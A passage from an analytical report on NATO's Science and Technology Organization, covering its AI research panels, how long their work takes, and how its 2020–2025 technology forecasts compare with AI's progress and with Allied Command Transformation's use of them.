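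Political agreement may be getting harder to reach. ICDS (2026), a defence research centre in Tallinn, argues that competition with China has led the United States to abandon many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy, while European allies still put more weight on safety and accountability. The STO can show governments how to keep people in control of AI but cannot require them to do so.

### Security, generative AI and agents

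The IST panel's recent work deals more with attack and failure. In October 2025 it held the IST-210 symposium in McLean, Virginia, on AI security and assurance for military systems. Security here means resistance to an enemy who tampers with a system, for example by painting a pattern on a vehicle so that a camera's software mistakes it for a civilian car. Assurance means having good reason to believe that the system will work as intended.

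The NATO S&T Journal invited expanded versions of selected papers for a special issue. It required substantial revisions, and the editors suggested adding new experiments and robustness tests. The journal scheduled the issue for autumn 2026, a year after the symposium.

In March 2026, specialists met for three days in Wachtberg, Germany, to discuss military uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. *NATO STO IST-238 Research Specialists' Meeting on "Military Applications of Generative AI"*, an event page from Belgium's Royal Military Academy (RMA), lists the meeting's aims as sharing knowledge of the technology and its military uses, and helping to start and coordinate further research in the STO. The meeting's main product was therefore contacts and project ideas, with slides to follow on the STO's website.

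The Turkish ministry lists a specialists' meeting on AI vulnerabilities, IST-241, for 2026 and 2027. The meeting can draw on the work of two task groups that run until 2027, one on AI assurance and security and the other on defence against attacks that deceive machine-learning systems.

A new task group on agentic AI for cyber defence in coalition networks is expected to run from 2026 to 2029. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of steps and can use other software to do so. In cyber defence, it might spot an intruder, trace the stolen password and lock the account within seconds. A coalition makes this harder because each nation controls its own network. If an agent in a Dutch system finds that the intruder came in through a Canadian one, someone must already have decided whether it may disconnect the Canadians during an operation. The group will therefore probably face the same questions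 about prior control as HFM-330.

Two more task groups, on explainable AI and on visual tools for human-centred AI, have the same dates. Another, IST-234, runs from 2025 to 2028 and studies how allies can exchange machine-learning models. It may be the most useful of these groups to ACT, because a common format would let one ally run a model that another had trained, and ACT could try out the format at CWIX.

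### What ACT gets from the panels

NATO bodies such as ACT have representatives on the panels and can propose studies, and organisations other than nations can contribute resources to the research. ACT can therefore help shape a question before a group fixes its plan of work. The nations bear most of the cost, so the panels are good value for ACT even if it uses only a few of the results.

The two organisations also meet at ACT's events, such as TIDE Sprint, a recurring workshop where military staff and engineers try to make allied information systems work together. NATO STO's *2023 Highlights* lists the STO's engagement in the 42nd TIDE Sprint among the year's activities. Scientists who attend can hear what problems users have, and ACT's staff can hear about research that is years from publication, though attendance does not show that either side changed its plans.

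ANTICIPE, a prototype from the task group IST-192 for exploring how AI could improve decisions in command and control, came closer to military use. The STO's entry for 2023 is labelled "ANTICIPE@STJU-23", apparently a reference to Steadfast Jupiter 2023, a large NATO command exercise. Taking a prototype to an exercise is a more serious step than presenting slides about it, because officers can find out whether it helps them. An exercise is still a trial, and adoption would mean that a headquarters kept using the tool afterwards or that ACT wrote a requirement for one like it.

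The STO's highlights for 2024 include an item on human factors in AI, in a chapter called "Informing NATO's Concepts". ACT is responsible for writing concepts, so one would expect this chapter to show how it uses panel research. The chapter's title shows that the STO wants the work to inform concepts, but only an ACT concept that drew on the research would show that it had done so.

No ACT requirement or concept is publicly known to rest on HFM-330's methods either, though the report expresses the hope that other researchers will develop them further. It has been out for less than a year, so this may change. For now, the panels' AI work has no known use comparable to MARCOM's daily use of Mainsail. This must be partly because panels usually produce reports, which can influence staff officers without leaving any trace in public documents.

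### Years of study, months between models

A panel can take nearly five years to turn an idea into a final report, while AI companies now replace their leading models within months. An idea that just misses a spring meeting waits until the autumn. An exploratory team then takes a year and, after another wait for a meeting, a task group takes three more.

HFM-330 fits this pattern. In 2024, Boardman and McNeish looked back on four years of its work, so it began around 2020, well before the public release of ChatGPT. The STO published HFM-330's report in December 2025.

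How much this delay matters depends on the subject. The conditions for human control do not change when a company releases a new model, and a definition that several nations accept may be worth waiting for. A list of ways to trick a particular language model could be useless before the panel approves it for publication. Even work on human control ages a little. Boardman and McNeish cite research which finds that the usual picture of one person supervising one machine fits poorly with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

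The Board knew that the programme needed to change and ordered a review in September 2022. In November 2023 it approved the outcome, the Collaborative Programme of Work Strategy 2024–2030. The strategy aims to turn research into military advantage with more agility, make the programme a strategic asset for the nations, attract talented scientists, and get results used in good time.

Some quicker formats already existed. Specialist teams can respond to an urgent question, and short "horizon scans" inform senior leaders about a new technology, as the STO's 2023 scan on AI did. The Board had also introduced "Challenges" in 2022, in which a lead nation has up to 24 months to define a problem and propose projects. Norway's Challenge on cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how an opponent thinks, brought together 75 people and produced nine project ideas. But a Challenge ends before the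 research starts, so if one of those ideas becomes a normal task group, the results are still three years away.

The most visible change is the eighth committee, for Technology and Science Incubation, which supports new fields before they fit into an established panel. Quantum technology is one of its first two themes, and the committee took over the earlier Challenge on that subject. This may well help quantum research, which had 31 activities scattered across the programme. AI is already based in IST and covered by most of the other panels, but the research is slow, and the strategy has not yet made it much faster. The task groups on agentic and explainable AI that start in 2026 are still due to finish in 2029.

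## The technology trends reports and ACT's use of them

The STO also publishes reports, based partly on the panels' studies, that cover many technologies and look 20 years ahead. ACT doesn't have to order these reports or find four nations to support them, because the STO has a duty under its Charter to advise NATO's leaders on emerging technologies.

The Office of the Chief Scientist wrote the first report in 2017 and later editions in 2020, 2023 and 2025. When NATO launched the 2020 edition, Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană said that it would "guide research at NATO and our Allies" (NATO's announcement). But all three later editions carry a disclaimer that the reports are advice to NATO and national leaders and do not represent the official position of NATO or any government.

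Reding and Eaton (2020) wrote *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* for staff officers as well as senior leaders. They wanted it to help guide the design of future military concepts and capabilities, which is ACT's job.

### How the STO makes its forecasts

Much of the raw material comes from Technology Watch Cards, on which panel members assess how mature a technology is and how it might affect the forces of NATO and its opponents. Reding and Eaton relied heavily on almost 100 of these cards. They also used workshops, national research programmes, other organisations' forecasts and the STO's horizon scans, in which scientists and senior officers spend two to six months on one subject and suggest where to invest. By 2020 the STO had done scans on laser weapons, quantum technologies and 3D optical imaging. Its scan on AI followed in 2023.

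The authors then divided each technology into narrower areas and rated each area in four main ways:

- **Impact** is the expected gain in performance. A gain of 10–50% is moderate, 50–100% is high, and anything above that is revolutionary, as is a task that used to be impractical. If a vehicle can search 10 square kilometres of seabed a day, a revolutionary improvement would let it search more than 20.
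- **Attention** is the level of public interest. It follows the "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner, from a first breakthrough through inflated hopes and disappointment to ordinary use. Google searches supplied some of the data.
- **Readiness** runs from 1 to 9 on a scale that NASA devised. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the system has proved itself in real missions.
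- **Horizon** is the year by which the technology should be fully mature.

Reding and Eaton call their definition of impact "somewhat subjective and imprecise". The rating depends on what one measures. For example, a program might triple the number of images an analyst can check without making the analyst more accurate. The horizon is more useful because people can check it later, although a single year hides large differences within a field as wide as "applied AI".

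The next edition, *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco et al., 2023), drew on more data, including a survey of the STO's network of experts and a collection of more than 4,000 publications. It also used STEAM, a program that the Chief Scientist's office had built with NATO's communications agency to find patterns in millions of scientific articles and abstracts. STEAM covered only work in English, a weakness in fields where China is a main competitor. In a foreword, Reding called STEAM's analysis "more indicative than definitive" and promised to add patents and other languages. The survey was also limited, because experts in defence research do not necessarily know what AI companies are about to release.

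### What the STO expected in 2020

NATO's defence ministers approved a list of seven emerging and disruptive technologies in October 2019: data, AI, autonomy, space, hypersonic weapons, quantum technologies and biotechnology. The STO added new materials and manufacturing as an eighth.

Reding and Eaton call a technology *emerging* if they expect it to mature between 2020 and 2040 and it is either not yet widely used or has unclear effects on NATO. They call it *disruptive* if they expect it to have a major effect on NATO in the same period. A technology can be both, so they sorted the eight by timing. They classed data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonic weapons as mainly disruptive, meaning these were already changing military capabilities or would do so within five to ten years. They classed quantum technologies, biotechnology and materials as emerging, which would need 10 to 20 years.

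The ratings for AI, and for two related areas from the chapter on autonomy, were as follows:

| Area | Expected impact | Readiness in 2020 | Mature by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms | Revolutionary | 4 | 2030 |
| Applied AI | Revolutionary | 6 | 2030 |
| Human-machine symbiosis | High | 4 | 2035 |
| Autonomous systems | Revolutionary | 6 | 2025 |
| Autonomous behaviour, such as swarming | High | 4 | 2030 |

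The trends report predicted that AI would affect armed forces mostly as a part of other systems. AI would combine data from many sensors, help analysts choose targets and suggest courses of action to commanders. One operator would control several drones. In cyber defence, software agents would respond to an attack before a human could understand it. Logistics was a good candidate for early use, because armed forces have much the same problems with stocks and repairs as companies.

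The reports also described several risks. AI systems depended on large, carefully prepared training datasets and could fail in unfamiliar conditions. An enemy might mislead them with small changes to their inputs, or use AI to imitate the voices of friendly commanders. Opponents with fewer legal and ethical limits might let AI handle every step from finding a target to attacking it. NATO members tested AI to different standards, had different rules on data and differed in how much they trusted AI. Companies might also refuse to explain how their systems worked, to protect trade secrets.

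Reding and Eaton were cautious about the longer-term future of AI. They saw early signs that research was reaching a plateau and cited others who feared another "AI winter", a period of slow progress and disappointment. They thought artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad abilities of a human, was unlikely within 20 years and perhaps impossible.

### How those forecasts look in late 2026

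OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three years after the report, and general-purpose models have improved quickly since then, without the expected plateau. The STO's date for advanced algorithms was therefore too late, at least for deep learning, which went from the laboratory to mass use well before 2030. That date may still be reasonable for chips that imitate the structure of the brain, which the STO put in the same category.

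The forecast on general intelligence runs to 2040, so it cannot have failed yet, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did. By late 2026, AI systems could finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These abilities are uneven and do not amount to human-level ability at every task, but they make it hard to keep calling general intelligence "potentially impossible".

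The 2025 date for autonomous systems was roughly right, since ACT's Task Force X was using uncrewed systems in the Baltic that June, though not continuously. Making many different machines work together is harder, and ACT and CMRE were still testing that in late 2026, which fits the STO's later date of 2030 for autonomous behaviour.

The forecast for applied AI is too vague to score as a whole. MARCOM's daily use of Mainsail comes close to the definition of level 9, four years early, but one successful program does not show that the whole field is mature. Nobody has published the before-and-after measurements that could show a "revolutionary" gain. The forecast for human-machine symbiosis is even vaguer. It describes people and machines as trusted partners but gives no test for when they have become so.

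Some of the undated predictions have proved accurate. Reding and Eaton wrote that AI would speed up scientific discovery, and NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* cites as an example the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, which went to work in which AI was central. The warning about convincing fakes has also come true.

In these few cases, the STO underestimated how fast general-purpose AI would advance, which companies were developing for a huge civilian market. It did better on uncrewed systems, whose progress depends partly on how fast armed forces can test them and connect them to older equipment. ACT might therefore do well to treat the STO's dates for commercial AI as probably too late and plan its trials accordingly.

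### From a list of technologies to six trends

Reding and colleagues described the 2023 edition, which covered ten technologies, as an update of the previous one. NATO's leaders had added two of the technologies at their 2022 Madrid summit: new materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion. The STO added a third, electronics and electromagnetics.

The STO published the update in March 2023, but the panels' watch cards dated from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. The STO was nevertheless aware of what generative AI could do, and used it to make many of the report's illustrations.

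NATO has since changed its official list again. Wilton Park, a British foreign policy forum, reports that NATO has removed data because it now counts as mature, and has added next-generation communications networks. The removal fits the 2020 forecast fairly well, in which the STO expected two of the four data areas to mature by 2025 and the other two by 2030.

On 9 April 2025 the STO released a very different kind of report. In place of a chapter on each technology, the NATO Science & Technology Organization described six "macro trends":

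- new areas of competition, such as space and cyberspace
- a race for AI and quantum superiority
- a revolution in biotechnology
- a growing divide in access to resources
- declining public trust
- the integration of technology, and dependence on it

The STO again surveyed its experts, searched its own programmes and held workshops, including one for young people. Its staff also used AI tools to analyse national strategies and think-tank reports.

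The chapter on AI is mainly about who will lead the field. The United States spent $806 billion on all research and development in 2021, and China spent $668 billion. Between 2019 and 2023, China overtook the United States in highly cited publications in five areas of AI research, although American institutions still employed more of the top researchers. The STO expects private companies to drive the competition. It tells the allies to pool money and expertise, and to secure the data, energy and skilled people that AI requires.

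Artificial general intelligence gets one sentence, after a remark on how generative AI will change research: "If Artificial General Intelligence is developed, its effects will be even more revolutionary." The STO gives no date or probability and does not say what the effects would be for armed forces. Its 2020 forecast was clear enough to check, though it may turn out badly wrong.

The public report now contains almost no AI forecasts with dates. A chart shows how the experts rated each trend's impact on NATO, from 0 to 10, and when they expect it to mature, between 2025 and 2045. The report gives no readiness levels for particular kinds of AI. The new format probably suits ministers, who need to see how technology affects trade, alliances and public opinion. It is less useful to an ACT officer who has to decide whether a tool will be ready for an exercise in 2029. A second, classified volume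 contains recommendations on equipping NATO for future warfighting and may give ACT more specific advice.

### Does the 2025 report neglect society?

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, criticizes the new approach on five grounds: a technocratic outlook, too little discussion of ethics, technological determinism, too little attention to disruptive paradigms, and an opaque method. Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it.

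The NATO Science & Technology Organization (STO) considers social context in its trends, which it calls "socio-technical". It describes how technology changes the competition between states and how that competition shapes which technologies they develop. It also discusses unequal access to AI, the loss of low-skilled jobs, children's dependence on technology and the effect of political polarisation on the spread of false information.

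The charge of determinism has more merit when applied to AI. The STO presents the race as a fact and advises leaders on how to win it. It mentions drawbacks, especially the energy AI will consume, and elsewhere recommends regulation and international norms. But it does not consider whether rivals might agree to slow down or limit some military uses of AI, or how such an agreement would affect the race.

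Its treatment of ethics is uneven. The chapter on biotechnology discusses brain implants for soldiers and their unknown health effects. The chapter on AI and quantum technologies mentions responsible use only as an aim of national AI strategies. A later chapter notes that allied militaries keep humans "in the loop" because AI is imperfect, and warns that relying on it too much could escalate a battle. That summary of the problem is fair, but it doesn't address how to tell whether the human has any real control, a harder question that the HFM panel was studying at the time.

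The complaint about method is the best founded. The STO describes its methods in less than a page and gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the questions they answered, whereas in 2023 it devoted an appendix of more than 20 pages to its survey. The complaint about disruptive paradigms also has support, because the STO gives general intelligence only one sentence, though few developments could do more to upset a 20-year outlook.

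### What ACT put into the reports

ACT was forecasting technology before the STO published its first trends report. In 2015, ACT produced a survey to help NATO's planners work out their long-term requirements. According to Reding and Eaton's summary, the survey listed six notable technologies, including robotics and information technology, but did not list AI separately.

ACT's part is clearest in the 2020 edition. ACT gave "strong support" to two STO workshops in 2018, where scientists and military staff discussed which technologies would be disruptive. In 2019 it joined a "vigorous debate" about them with the STO and NATO's civilian staff, around the time that ministers approved the list. The 2020 edition also draws on ACT's 2015 survey and its *Framework for Future Alliance Operations* (2018), which describes the wars NATO might have to fight.

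In 2023 and 2025, the STO again named ACT among the bodies that had supported it. In 2025 it also thanked ACT for its input and cited ACT documents on competition in cyberspace and on operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. These acknowledgements do not show whether ACT changed any rating or conclusion.

### What ACT took from them

The clearest evidence of ACT using the STO's technology trends reports is in its *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), a study of the security environment up to 2043. ACT worked on the study from October 2022 to November 2023, with 800 participants in workshops and other meetings. The study identified 170 trends and reduced them to seven "drivers of change", one of which is the "Age of AI".

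In the chapter on that driver, ACT cites the STO's 2023 report by name for the view that advanced military technologies will be intelligent, interconnected, decentralised and digital. The citation shows that ACT's analysts used the report, but those four words are too general to help a planner decide what to buy or test, and the STO had already published nearly the same ones in 2020. ACT also makes more specific points about AI. It warns, for example, that systems which automatically attribute an attack to a culprit could start a crisis before leaders can intervene, but it does not credit the STO with that point.

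NATO Allied Command Transformation describes its findings as "in synergy" with the STO's trend analysis and lists the STO among the intended users of its study. The two draw on each other's work, so a planner should not count their shared conclusions as two independent forecasts, though the conclusions may still be right. ACT's early foresight studies fed into its 2018 framework, which the STO used in 2020. ACT then cited the STO's next report, and the STO cited ACT in 2025. This resembles the circular reporting that Granak and colleagues warned about in military intelligence.

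There is less evidence of joint work on ACT's side. The STO names the people who wrote its reports, while ACT credits a "Strategic Foresight team", so shared authorship is hard to establish. ACT's list of its workshops gives their locations and subjects but does not mention the STO.

ACT's later studies could spread the STO's ideas further. In 2022 ACT set up a two-year cycle that starts with a general analysis of trends, followed by a study of the future operating environment. The second study, planned for 2024, was meant to turn the trends into military problems and serve as a basis for new concepts. ACT says its earlier studies were among the foundations of the Warfighting Capstone Concept, which NATO's leaders approved in 2021.

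A citation in one of these studies would still not show that a forecast had changed a decision. That would require evidence that ACT had acted differently because of the forecast, for example by bringing forward an AI experiment because the STO expected the technology to mature sooner. No public document records such a case. The closest example concerns NATO's list of technologies, to which the STO added materials in 2020 as an area for future consideration. Two years later, NATO's leaders made materials an official priority. The report may have helped to persuade them, but they made the decision, not ACT, and it did not directly concern AI.
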